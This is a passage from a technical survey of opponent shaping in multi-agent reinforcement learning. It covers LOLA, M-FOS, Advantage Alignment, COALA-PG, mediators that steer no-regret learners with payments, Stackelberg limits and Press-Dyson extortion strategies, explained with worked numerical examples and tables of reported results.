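where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the target's parameters. If this step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the steering agent's return after it:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The gradient ∇₂V₁ measures how much the steering agent would gain from a small change in each of the target's parameters. Multiplying it by the target's step gives the steering agent's gain from that step.

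To improve θ₁, the steering agent needs the slope of this expression with respect to its own parameters. Both Δθ₂ and ∇₂V₁ depend on θ₁, so the product has two slopes to add together. One comes from the change in the target's step, and the other from the change in how much a given step is worth to the steering agent. Foerster and colleagues keep only the slope that comes from the target's step, because their aim is to shape the direction of the target's learning. Their update, with δ as the steering agent's learning rate, is

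θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂]

Without the last term, this is a naive learner's update. The last term contains ∇₁∇₂V₂, a table of second derivatives that measures how each of the steering agent's parameters changes the slopes that the target follows. The term pushes θ₁ toward values that make the target's next step more useful to the steering agent.

LOLA's extra term is zero if the steering agent's parameters have no effect on the target's slopes. This happens in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the target's slope is always −1, so LOLA acts like a naive learner there.

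### Looking further ahead

How much an agent loses by looking only one step ahead is easiest to see in a game where each agent controls a single number. The steering agent chooses x and the target chooses y, with these values:

- steering agent: V₁ = y − x²/2
- target: V₂ = xy − y²/2

A high y raises the steering agent's payoff, and a high x lowers it. The slope of the target's payoff with respect to y is x − y, so the target moves y towards x and settles at y = x.

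Direct optimisation treats y as fixed. The steering agent then gains nothing by raising x, so it chooses x = 0. The target follows it to y = 0, and both end with a value of 0.

Suppose instead that the steering agent anticipates one step of the target's learning, with a step size of 0.5. It expects y to move halfway towards x, to 0.5x + 0.5y. Its value after that step would be 0.5x + 0.5y − x²/2, which is highest at x = 0.5. LOLA's update stops at the same point, because the extra term, 0.5 × 1 × 1, cancels the naive slope of −x. Once the target settles at y = 0.5, the steering agent's value is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

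An agent that plans over the full horizon knows that y will eventually equal x, so it maximises x − x²/2 by choosing x = 1, which gives a value of 0.5. One-step anticipation does worse because it counts only part of the target's eventual response. With an assumed step size of 0.1, the agent would choose x = 0.1 and end with a value of 0.095, even though the target would still settle at y = x.

M-FOS adds up the returns of every episode, including those before the target has settled. Suppose a series lasts four episodes, and the target starts at y = 0 and moves halfway towards x after each one. The best plan is x = 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and finally 0, for a total return of about 0.79. Choosing x = 0.5 every time gives about 0.56. The last episode has no later behaviour to influence, so the best choice there is direct optimisation, as with the final defection in the two-episode prisoner's dilemma.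 With two episodes left, the best choice is the same as LOLA's, because only one of the target's updates still matters.

The target also does better under steering in this game, rising from 0 to 0.5 over the full horizon. But this is a feature of the chosen values and not of the method. Suppose the target's value is xy − y²/2 − x instead. The subtracted x doesn't depend on y, so the target's slope is still x − y and it learns exactly as before. The steering agent's best choices are also the same as before, but the target now does worse the further ahead the steering agent looks:

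| Steering agent's method | x and final y | Steering agent's value | Target's original value | Target's value with x subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step anticipation | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Full horizon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mechanism does not account for the target's welfare. LOLA's formula uses the slopes of V₂ and how they change, but never the level of V₂. In M-FOS, the target's rewards affect the objective only through the learning rule f. The target's own learning does not protect it here, because no choice of y reduces the x subtracted from its payoff. It could protect itself only if it had another move, such as refusing to play, that reduced the steering agent's payoff when x was high.

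### Repairs to the one-step method

Several later methods kept LOLA's basic calculation and tried to correct its faults. One fault comes from the slope that Foerster and colleagues left out, which lets an agent adapt to the step it predicts the other will take. The slope they kept lets the agent change that step. An agent that only tries to change the other's learning can push ahead on the assumption that the other will give way. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that keeping both slopes was essential for stable learning. Its method, SOS, therefore blends LOLA with LookAhead, a more cautious method that, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong guarantees that learning will converge.

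Assuming a naive target also causes a problem when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner when calculating its update. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each acts as though it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents usually crashed in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose heavily if neither swerves. COLA instead learns update rules that are consistent with each other when both agents are shaping.

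COLA also points out that the learning rate LOLA assumes for the target may differ from the real one. A related weakness is that LOLA's step depends on the parameters that describe a policy, which can differ between networks even when the policy is the same. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), or POLA, is designed to remove this dependence.

LOLA also needs the target's parameters, though it can estimate them from the target's observed behaviour. Its second derivatives are very noisy when an agent estimates them from samples of play. Garcia Segura and colleagues argue that LOLA's refinements share its core limitations: they assume knowledge of how the target learns, need higher derivatives and consider only the immediate effect on the target's updates.

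Other methods look many steps ahead but choose only the steering agent's starting policy, and assume that both agents take ordinary gradient steps from there. Lu and colleagues built one to compare with M-FOS. In the game with x and y, under such a method, a high starting x would shrink towards 0 as the steering agent followed its own gradient, and the target's y would follow it down. M-FOS can instead keep x high for as long as that benefits the steering agent.

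### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) avoid calculating the target's learning step. They instead use an action's *advantage*, which is the return expected after taking it minus the average return expected from the same situation. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its expected return, and that the target is more likely to choose actions from which it expects higher returns, with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the expected return and β measures how sharply the target responds to differences in it.

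The return that the target expects from an action depends partly on how the steering agent will respond, so the steering agent can change how likely the target is to choose that action by changing its responses. It should respond in ways that raise the target's return after actions that were good for the steering agent, and lower it after actions that were bad for the steering agent.

The method puts this into practice by replacing the steering agent's own advantage in an ordinary policy update with

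A* = A¹ₜ + βγ(γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)A²ₜ

Here A¹ and A² are the advantages of the steering agent and the target, t is the current round, and γ is the discount that gives less weight to rounds further apart. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the steering agent so far.

For example, take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the steering agent and 1 for the target. If the only earlier round had an advantage of 1 for the steering agent, A* is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31. Learning then makes cooperation more likely, even though the steering agent's own advantage from cooperating now is negative. If the earlier round had an advantage of −1 instead, A* is −1.31 and cooperation becomes less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this rule learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

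The formula includes the target's advantage only because the steering agent is maximising its own return. Whenever the interaction has gone badly for the steering agent, the extra term favours harming the target. The derivation simplifies the target's response by ignoring the requirement that the probabilities of the target's actions add up to one.

This method's immediate predecessor is *LOQA*, which also influences the target through the target's expected returns. Duque and colleagues show that LOQA's extra term differs from theirs only in one scaling factor. They also prove that LOLA's term can be written as a product of the two agents' advantages, under a strong condition on how the target's parameters relate to its choices. The new method keeps this product but needs no second derivatives or imagined updates, so it takes much less compute and works with large networks.

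To calculate A², however, the steering agent has to train a second network on the target's rewards to estimate the target's expected return. Real agents often have to guess one another's rewards. Duque and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation game in which players normally keep the values of items private, but they made the values public. They explain that the method uses the opponent's value function, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

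They also prove that the method preserves Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The extra term is zero at these equilibria. This is useful if the agents have reached a good equilibrium, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the extra term doesn't move agents away from it. The game with x and y has an equilibrium at x = 0 and y = 0, and the steering agent can gain only by moving away from it.

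Later work applies the method to other settings. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to be cooperative but hard to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two agents, which adds up the extra terms for all the others. The sum in brackets is the same in each term because it depends only on how well the agent itself has been doing. So if one of the others has harmed the agent, the formula favours actions that hurt any of them, including those that did no harm.

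### Learning from many games at once

Advantage Alignment rewards and punishes the target's actions within an episode. Unlike M-FOS and SHAPER, it doesn't plan how the target's policy will develop over a series of episodes. Learning over a whole series is difficult because a move in an early episode may bring a reward only after the target has updated its policy several times. Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary training worked in their longest games. It makes many random changes to a network and moves the network towards those that raise its total score. This method doesn't have to identify which moves earned the reward, but for the same reason it needs more experience to learn.

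*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) traces part of the difficulty of steering to how targets learn. A target usually updates its policy from a batch of games, so one move has only a small effect on the update. But the updated policy applies in every game of the next episode. A steering agent that considers only the game in which it made the move will miss nearly all of the benefit.

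Suppose the target learns from 100 games at a time, and the steering agent cooperates once in one of them, which lowers its own return by 1. This makes the target slightly more cooperative, which raises the steering agent's return by 0.03 in each game of the next episode. The total gain over the 100 games is 3, so cooperating was worthwhile. But if only the game where it cooperated is counted, the gain is 0.03 and the move appears to lose 0.97.

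The method of Meulemans and colleagues, COALA-PG, credits each move with the later rewards from all the games. For a move in game b, the credit is

(1/B) × (remaining reward in game b this episode) + (1/B) × (reward in all B games in later episodes)

where B is the number of games in the batch. In the example, this gives −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, so learning makes the move more likely. The method then adds up the resulting learning signals from all the games. If it averaged them instead, the signal would shrink towards zero as the batch grew.

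Meulemans and colleagues prove that, on average, this rule gives the correct gradient of the steering agent's total return. They also show that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. This bias mattered less in the original prisoner's dilemma experiments, because Lu and colleagues calculated the returns exactly and used policies with only a few parameters. Agents that used the M-FOS rule to train a large network from samples of play ended up defecting against each other.

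Like SHAPER, COALA-PG uses a single recurrent network. The network receives the moves from every episode in the trial. The method needs no second derivatives and no access to the target's policy, rewards or learning rule. A many-step version of LOLA is a special case of the same calculation, which COALA-PG estimates without differentiating through the target's updates.

The target's learning rule must still stay the same throughout training, so that the steering agent faces a fixed environment in which ordinary reinforcement learning applies. This condition fails when the target is also learning to steer. A LOLA agent that took this into account would have to calculate how the other agent calculates its own response, and so on without end. M-FOS avoids this because it learns only from results, but where two M-FOS agents end up depends heavily on where they start.

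Lu and colleagues therefore first train each agent against naive learners only, then gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues keep naive learners in the group throughout, so every steering agent still meets targets whose learning it can observe. They don't tell the agent whether it is facing a naive learner or another steering agent, so it has to infer this from the context.

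## Steering with payments, and the limits set by how the target learns

The steering agents described so far influence a target through their own play, but an agent that can change the target's rewards doesn't have to be a player. A government that subsidises a new technology, for example, changes what firms gain by adopting it without running a firm itself. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) calls such an agent a mediator. The mediator watches others play a game repeatedly and pays them according to what they do.

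With unlimited money, the mediator could pay the players enough in every round to choose any actions it wants. It is harder to change their behaviour with payments that shrink towards zero.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. A stag takes two people to catch and is worth 4 to each. A hare is always worth 3, and someone who hunts stag alone gets 0. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, so it beats hare only when p is above 0.75. Two naive learners who both start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag will therefore drift towards hare and end up with 3 each, although they could have had 4.

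Now suppose a mediator promises each hunter 3.1 for hunting stag if the partner hunts hare, and 0.1 for hunting stag if the partner does too:

| A hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without the promise | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0 + 3.1 = 3.1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now better whatever the partner does, because its advantage over hare has risen from 4p − 3 to p + 0.1, which is positive for every p. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays each only 0.1 a round. It owes the large payment only when one hunts stag alone, which the promise makes rare.

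If the hunters are naive learners, the mediator can stop paying after a few steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of hunting stag rises from 0.5 to 0.56, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.78 over four steps. Once it is above 0.75, both hunters keep moving towards stag without payments. If they play one round before each step, the mediator has by then paid each hunter about 3 on average, and each hunter eventually gains 1 a round for as long as they keep hunting together.

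This works because hunting stag together is already a Nash equilibrium, so once both hunters are doing it, neither wants to switch. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. To sustain cooperation, a mediator would have to pay each player more than 1 in every round, and the players would go back to defecting when the payments ended.

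### From the example to an algorithm

Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to targets whose learning algorithm the mediator doesn't know. They assume only that each target is a *no-regret learner*. A learner's regret after T rounds is what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, however the other players behave. Many standard algorithms have this property, and their total regret typically grows no faster than the square root of T.

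The mediator knows the game, the equilibrium it wants, and an upper limit on the players' regret. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pays a player who plays its part of the equilibrium a small bonus α if everyone else does the same, and 1 + α if anyone does not. A player who departs from the equilibrium gets nothing. If dᵢ is the probability that player i plays its part, the expected payment is

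pᵢ = dᵢ × (1 + α − the product of dⱼ over all other players j)

In the stag hunt with a bonus of 0.1, this rule would set the promised payment to a lone stag hunter at 4.1, because it covers the full range of payoffs, from 0 to 4, plus the bonus. A promise of 3.1 is enough, because a lone stag hunter gets only 3 less than they would have got by hunting hare.

The stag hunt also shows why the rule works on any no-regret learner. Suppose a hunter's total regret, with payments included, is at most the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 100. Each round of hunting hare gave the hunter at least 0.1 less than stag would have, so the hunter chose hare in at most 1,000 rounds, or 10% of the total. After a million rounds, the limit is 10,000, or 1%.

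A larger bonus makes the learner lose more from each departure, so it departs less often, but the mediator has to pay the bonus in almost every round. If the bonus is b and the average regret is r, the average payment to a hunter is at most b for the bonus plus 3r/b for compensation when the partner hunts hare. This limit is lowest when b = √(3r). If r falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, the limit then falls only in inverse proportion to the fourth root, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

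For n players with regret of at most R(T), Zhang and colleagues set ε = 4nR(T)/T and α = √ε. They prove that the average payment to any player and the distance from the desired play are then both at most 2√ε. The distance compares how often each outcome occurred with how often it would occur in equilibrium. The result therefore concerns averages over the whole period and doesn't guarantee equilibrium play in any particular round.

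The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. Against naive learners, the mediator in the stag hunt could stop after spending about 3 on each hunter. But some no-regret learners stay at the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium after payments, and take the money whenever it is not. The mediator must pay at least some minimum amount each time it makes the worse equilibrium unattractive, so a fixed budget covers only a limited number of such rounds. The players then return to the worse equilibrium, and their regret stays within the permitted bound throughout.

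### What the mediator can observe

In a game with one simultaneous move, the mediator can learn everything it needs by watching the play. In a game with several moves, such as poker, a player's strategy also covers situations that never came up. If the mediator can observe these full strategies, then in Zhang and colleagues' scheme it can compensate each player for the others' departures from the equilibrium, so that the player has the same incentives as if everyone else were following it. The payments again shrink as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, and no single payment has to be large.

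If the mediator sees only the moves actually made, no fixed limit on the size of each payment is enough to steer players in every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with many players. In most rounds, one randomly selected player chooses alone, and hare is the better choice. Occasionally the whole group hunts, with players choosing in turn until someone picks hare. Players cannot tell which kind of round they are in.

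When everyone is hunting hare, the mediator has to make stag attractive to someone without having to make large payments once everyone hunts stag. It can do this only by paying a player who goes first in a group hunt, picks stag and sees the next player pick hare. With n players, this situation arises only 1/n as often as the one in which that player chooses alone, so the payment has to be at least n/2 to outweigh a hare worth 1/2. Any fixed limit on payments is therefore too low if the game has enough players.

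Steering is possible again if the limit can rise in proportion to the eighth root of the number of rounds. Average payments then fall slowly, in inverse proportion to the same root, so 10,000 times as many rounds reduce them to about a third. These are worst-case guarantees. In experiments with one standard learning algorithm, Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed limit of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium.

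Payments alone also fail when the desired equilibrium requires players to randomise. The mediator then has to recommend actions as well, and it pays the players for following its recommendations.

### What a steering agent can gain through its own play

An agent that steers only through its own moves cannot add to the target's rewards, so the game limits what it can achieve. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the best result a player can secure by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player reply optimally. In the game with x and y, the Stackelberg value was 0.5, which the steering agent reached by planning over the full horizon.

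Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a steering agent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. The steering agent plays the strategy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the target's best. Any other reply then adds to the target's regret, as hunting hare did in the stag hunt, so a no-regret learner can choose it only rarely. The proof assumes the target has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

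Whether the steering agent can do better than the Stackelberg value depends on how the target learns. Many popular no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*, which means that they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this is a costly habit. The steering agent chooses the row, the target chooses the column, and the steering agent's payoff comes first. The 0.01 stands for a small positive number:

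| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering agent wants to play Bottom while the target plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the target's best reply is Middle, and the steering agent loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whatever the target replies. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

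Suppose instead that the steering agent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a target that always picks the column with the highest total so far. In the first half, the target settles on Left, and the totals reach 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the steering agent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but it takes the whole second half to make up its deficit of 500. The target therefore plays Right almost until the end, and the steering agent earns about 990, or nearly 1 a round.

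The target has no regret in the usual sense, because its total is about 0 and no single column would have earned more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds. But it would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle every time it played Right. The increase from replacing each action with another in this way is called *swap regret*, and a *no-swap-regret learner* keeps the average of this larger quantity close to zero as well.

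Deng and colleagues prove that the steering agent cannot do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. It also applies to every no-regret learner in games where the target has only two actions, because low ordinary regret then implies low swap regret.

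A learner also needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a steering agent earns substantially more per round, on average, than its Stackelberg value. That game may give the steering agent a great many actions, so the result doesn't mean that such a learner is vulnerable in every game it is likely to play.

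Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extend these limits to situations where the steering agent sends the target a signal before it acts. One example is persuasion, in which a sender who knows the facts chooses what to reveal. The conditions on the target are stricter here because they must allow for its response to each signal:

- If the target has *contextual* no-regret, meaning that no fixed rule from signals to actions would have done much better, the steering agent can get at least the Stackelberg value minus an amount proportional to the square root of the average regret.
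- If the target has contextual no-swap-regret, so that a rule that also takes account of the action it was about to play wouldn't have helped much either, the steering agent can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most an amount proportional to the average swap regret.

Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.01 could lower the steering agent's average payoff by 0.1, whereas an average swap regret of 0.01 could raise it by only 0.01. The loss can be larger because a target with an average regret of 0.01 can still choose an action that is worse for it by 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds, and the steering agent may lose a full point each time.

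The upper limit holds even if the steering agent knows the target's algorithm and has information that the target lacks. But it can fail when the target has private information, as in an auction where a bidder knows what an item is worth to it and the seller does not. Lin and Chen cite earlier work in which a steering agent exploits even no-swap-regret learners in games of this kind.

The lower limit is also more complicated when there are several targets. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the steering agent gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. That value assumes the targets reply with a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but learners can instead settle into a correlated equilibrium, where their choices are linked as if they were following a shared signal. The steering agent can still secure the best result available to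 it when the targets reply with a correlated equilibrium.

These results assume that the steering agent already knows the game. If it doesn't, it must also find the best strategy to commit to, which can be harder against mean-based learners even though they are easier to exploit. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a steering agent can find that strategy fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but against mean-based learners the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. Mean-based learners are harder to experiment on because they respond slowly to change.

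### When the mediator doesn't know the game

A mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs cannot tell how much to promise. If a player is a no-regret learner, the mediator can't find the right amount by raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it. The learner responds to all its past experience as well as the current offer, so it may switch long after the payment became high enough.

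*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adjusting the payments each round. The mediator lowers the payment for the action the player has just chosen and raises the others to keep the total constant, until every action is equally good for the player once payments are included. The average payments then offset the differences between the player's own payoffs, so the mediator can infer those differences from the payments.

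For example, suppose action A is worth 0.2 to the player and B is worth 0.6, and the two payments must add up to 2. The payments start at 1 each. The player prefers B, so the mediator lowers the payment for B and raises the payment for A until they average about 0.8 for B and 1.2 for A. Each action is then worth about 1.4, including its payment, and the mediator can infer that B is worth 0.4 more than A without payments. The mediator can learn only such differences, but it needs nothing more, because adding the same amount to both payoffs would not change the player's behaviour.

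With several players, the mediator studies one at a time. It sends each of the others a signal specifying an action and pays them well for taking it, which keeps their behaviour nearly constant. The signals also separate a player's experience of being studied from its earlier experience, provided the player has low regret for each signal individually.

The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of action combinations, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. The mediator also pays throughout, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the smallest possible total payment is proportional to the smallest possible number of rounds.

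Once the mediator knows the game well enough, it can start steering. It chooses the outcome worth the most to it after payments, and adds a small extra payment to cover any remaining error. Here the payments don't have to vanish, so if mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth enough to the mediator, it can keep paying for it indefinitely. Its average result approaches the best it could have guaranteed against no-regret learners had it known the game from the start, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds.

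In this model, the players don't see the payment rule before they act. They discover it through the rewards they receive. Steering by payment is therefore not always an open offer, which matters for whether it counts as manipulation.

### When the mediator doesn't know how the target learns

The no-regret assumption covers many algorithms but may describe people poorly, since they often give too much weight to recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) studies targets whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards, like the naive learners in the stag hunt. The mediator knows the game but not exactly how the targets update their policies. It has a list of possible update rules, one of which is correct, and can simulate each of them.

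The mediator cannot reset the real targets, so it gets only one attempt at steering them, and Huang and colleagues train its strategy entirely in simulation. The strategy depends on how the targets have responded so far, which lets the mediator work out which rule they follow while steering them. Training rewards the mediator for the targets' final behaviour and subtracts the cost of the payments.

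In one experiment, two learners played a stag hunt for 500 steps. Their learning rate varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator didn't know which. Huang and colleagues compared three strategies from 25 different starting points. Success means that the players' total payoff ended within 0.01 of the best possible:

| Mediator's strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
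|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed from behaviour | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator that wrongly assumes the learners are fast pays too little and usually fails, while one that wrongly assumes they are slow succeeds but overpays by nearly half. The strategy that infers their speed avoids most of the failures and most of the overpayment, though it still fails with slow learners about one time in eight.

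A second experiment had ten targets, some of which learned more slowly when payments were high and could therefore collect more money along the way. Each target could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. The mediator could recognise the slow types only by offering enough to trigger the slowdown. When it chose payments to tell the types apart, it identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps and then steered the group nearly as well as a mediator that knew the types from the start. With random payments, identification took more than 300 steps.

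Both experiments assume that the mediator's list includes the target's true learning rule. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) addresses targets whose learning rules and preferences differ from those the mediator met in training. Its mediator learns a model that predicts the target's behaviour, and it trains on many simulated targets so that it can adapt to a new one after very few interactions. Each intervention on the target's rewards has a cost, so the mediator also has to learn when not to intervene.

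Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on targets that always gave their best reply. The mediator quickly reached the Stackelberg solution, but needed far more data when its observations were noisy. They then tested it on targets that learned by trial and error which action paid best, and that balanced trying new actions against repeating good ones in ways new to the mediator. The mediator did better than those with only the predictive model or only the training for quick adaptation, both on first contact with the target and after one earlier run.

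### Users who misreport to their own agents

A learning agent often acts for a user. For example, an advertiser may tell a program what a sale is worth and let it learn how to bid in online auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) ask whether users should report truthfully to their own agents. They model the problem as a meta-game in which users choose what to report, and each user's result depends on the long-run outcome of the agents' learning.

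The game with x and y shows how a false report can help the user who makes it. The first user's true payoff is y − x²/2, and an agent that learns naively from it ends with a payoff of 0, as before. Suppose the user instead tells the agent that the payoff is x − x²/2. The agent then moves to x = 1, the other agent follows it to y = 1, and the user's true payoff is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

That is the Stackelberg value, and the user has secured it with a naive learner that cannot steer, because the false report has the same effect as a commitment. The second user has nothing to gain by misreporting in return, since the first agent goes to x = 1 whatever y is. In other games, both users may have a reason to misreport. Kolumbus and Nisan find that users generally have an incentive to do so, and that the result can be very different from what an analysis of the true payoffs would predict.

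## What happens when artificial agents steer each other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a steering agent can give its target a reason to cooperate and still keep most of the gain for itself. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a policy needs to remember only the previous round to do this, and that the target cannot escape the unequal split by playing differently.

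### How extortion works

*Extortion* ties the two players' long-run scores together. Let s₁ be the steering agent's average payoff per round, s₂ the target's, and P the payoff each gets when both defect. An extortionate policy ensures that

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P)

however the target plays. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With the payoffs given earlier, P is −2, so a factor of 3 means that the steering agent gains three times as much over mutual defection as the target does.

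Such a policy is easy to construct. Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of −2, so a player's gain over mutual defection is its payoff in a round plus 2. After each round, the steering agent subtracts three times the target's gain from its own gain and divides the result by 10. Its probability of cooperating in the next round is this number if it has just defected, or 1 plus this number if it has just cooperated.

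| Last round | Steering agent's gain minus 3 × target's gain | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Only the steering agent cooperated | −1 − 6 = −7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Only the target cooperated | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Over a long game these additions and subtractions must average zero, because otherwise the steering agent's rate of cooperation would rise or fall forever. Each entry in the middle column is ten times the corresponding addition or subtraction, so that column also averages zero, which is the linear relation with χ = 3. The target's moves determine how often each outcome occurs, but they cannot change this average.

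The policy has these results against three simple targets:

| How often the target cooperates | Steering agent's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time, at random | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

A target that cares only about its own score does best in the last row, even though the steering agent defects in two rounds out of seven. Because the scores move together, the target cannot lower the steering agent's score without also lowering its own. Press and Dyson simulated targets that learned in small steps against a policy with a factor of 5, and every one ended up cooperating fully, though they did not prove that every learner would.

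A greedier steering agent gives the target less reason to cooperate. If the target always cooperates, the steering agent must cooperate in more than half of the rounds for the target to average better than −2. The steering agent's own average then stays below −0.5, the Stackelberg value of the repeated game.

Refusing can make sense for a target that believes the steering agent may change its policy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The target gives up some of its score in the hope of a better offer. But if the steering agent has fixed its policy, refusing achieves nothing. A longer memory doesn't help the target either.

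Press and Dyson also found policies that fix the target's average score at any chosen value between the scores for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, whatever the target does. A steering agent can reward any behaviour by switching slowly between such policies, even an arbitrary pattern in the target's last thousand moves. This lets it do some of what a mediator does with payments, using only its own moves.

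### What M-FOS learned to do

Press and Dyson derived extortion mathematically. Ten years later, Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS had learned it by playing, which they believed no learning algorithm had done before.

When M-FOS played a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round and the naive learner averaged −2.14. Two naive learners playing each other average −1.98 each, so M-FOS did much better than a naive learner would have, and its opponent did slightly worse. LOLA, which anticipates only one learning step, averaged −1.30 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.52.

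M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often enough. It then alternated between a policy close to extortion and one that defected, and the learner's behaviour swung back and forth in response.

The target's score of −2.14 is lower than extortion alone could produce. A player who always defects gets at least −2 in every round, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting throughout. It lost more because it learns in small steps. When M-FOS switches to defection, the target is still cooperating in many rounds and gets −3 in each of them. For example, if a target always cooperates through two episodes of the factor-3 policy above and then one episode of pure defection, it averages −2.05 over the three episodes and the steering agent averages −0.48. The steering agent has to return to extortion before the target learns to defect.

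Lu and colleagues tested this explanation on a target that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand learning steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' scores fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under extortion. The factor-3 policy earns the same −0.71 against a target that always cooperates. Slow learning therefore seems to explain part of the naive learner's loss, but a target that takes each new policy as given can be exploited even if it learns quickly.

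Lu and colleagues' main results take the better of M-FOS's two training algorithms for each opponent. The separate results, with M-FOS's score first, are:

| Target | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| Method that learns only a starting policy | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

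M-FOS exploited naive learners whether it was trained with PPO or a genetic algorithm. Against LOLA, the PPO version ended up close to mutual cooperation, and only the genetic algorithm version exploited its opponent. Neither version got the best result against both opponents. M-FOS can therefore exploit LOLA, but not every M-FOS agent will.

Exploitation also appeared in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Two naive learners average zero, but M-FOS won 0.20 a round from a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it towards one side and then moving before it could catch up. A no-regret learner could not lose like this indefinitely, but a learner that takes fixed-size steps is not guaranteed to be one.

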